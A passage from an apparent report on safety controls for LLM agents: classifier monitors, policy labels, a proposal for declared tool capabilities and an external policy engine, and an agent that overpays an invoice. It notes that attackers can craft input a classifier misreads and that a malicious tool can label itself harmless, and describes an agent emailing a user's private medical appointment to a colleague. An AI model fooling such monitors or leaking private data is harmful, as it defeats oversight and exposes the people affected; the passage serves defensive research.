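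The test used randomly generated probabilities and left out the most complicated cases, so it is little evidence of the error rates of real classifiers. The method also rests on the assumption that an attacker can't make the tools fail more often. It is therefore better suited to honest mistakes than to attacks, because an attacker who writes the input can look for text that the classifier gets wrong. On long runs, the worst-case risk can rise to 100% even if every step is fairly safe, and the monitor would then block everything. Someone also has to describe in advance how each command passes on sensitive data, which is impossible for an agent that writes its own scripts.

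### Who writes the labels and policies

All these checks depend on someone specifying what is sensitive, whom to trust and which actions matter. Santos-Grueiro measured this work for 24 kinds of action, which had 149 arguments in total. Of these, 85 needed protection, and the policies came with 141 tests. A review of the first version of the policies found 18 gaps, half of them serious. In some, the policy treated an argument as harmless text although it could change what the system did.

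*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing the job between the developers of the tools and the developer of the agent. Each tool's developer would have to declare, in a standard format, what the tool can do, whether its data is confidential, and whether its output is trustworthy. The agent's developer would write the rules, starting from an analysis of what could go wrong for each person the agent affects.

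They illustrate this with an agent that resolves calendar clashes. A user adds an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, which overlaps with a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and, with no attacker involved, emails her colleague, mentioning the appointment as the reason. The analysis starts with what the people involved value, here privacy for the user and prompt notice for her colleagues, and turns each value into a rule that a program can check. No email may contain event details that are private to someone other than the recipient, and after every change to an event, the agent must email every attendee.

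A policy engine outside the agent would then block some actions, require others, allow safe ones, and ask the user about the rest. The strictest policy would forbid emails after the agent has read the calendar, but then the agent couldn't tell anyone about the change. A more useful policy would hide unrelated events from the model before it writes the email. The researchers ran a checker on a small formal model of the agent. Without the rules, the checker quickly found a run that leaked private data. With them, it found no such run among those of limited length that it examined.

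This approach suits agents with a narrow job, as Doshi and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose assistant might disappoint the people it deals with. The approach also depends on accurate labels. A company can trust the labels on its own tools, but a stranger who publishes a malicious tool can label it harmless. Doshi and colleagues suggest using only approved suppliers or having someone certify the labels. An analyser could also check some labels against the tool's code, as Adam and colleagues' prototype does for effects on files and networks.

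### A permitted mistake

In 35 of Santos-Grueiro's 400 runs on code repositories, the gate authorised the agent's action and the agent carried it out, but the task failed even though nothing had gone wrong with the permissions. In a separate review of 40 tasks that had passed every check, 11 needed a person to look at the result, for reasons such as a missing test.

The same can happen with money. Suppose the employee asks her agent to pay what the company owes Acme. The company's records contain an invoice for $4,200 and a credit note for $700, but the agent pays $4,200 instead of the $3,500 owed. Nobody has injected anything. Static analysis would approve the plan, because the account number and the amount both come from trusted records. The gate would allow the payment, because the recipient is right and the permission is unused. The agent is also relatively secure, because a model that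 ignored every injection could make the same mistake.

The company could add a rule that subtracts credit notes, but only after somebody has thought of it or noticed the missing $700.
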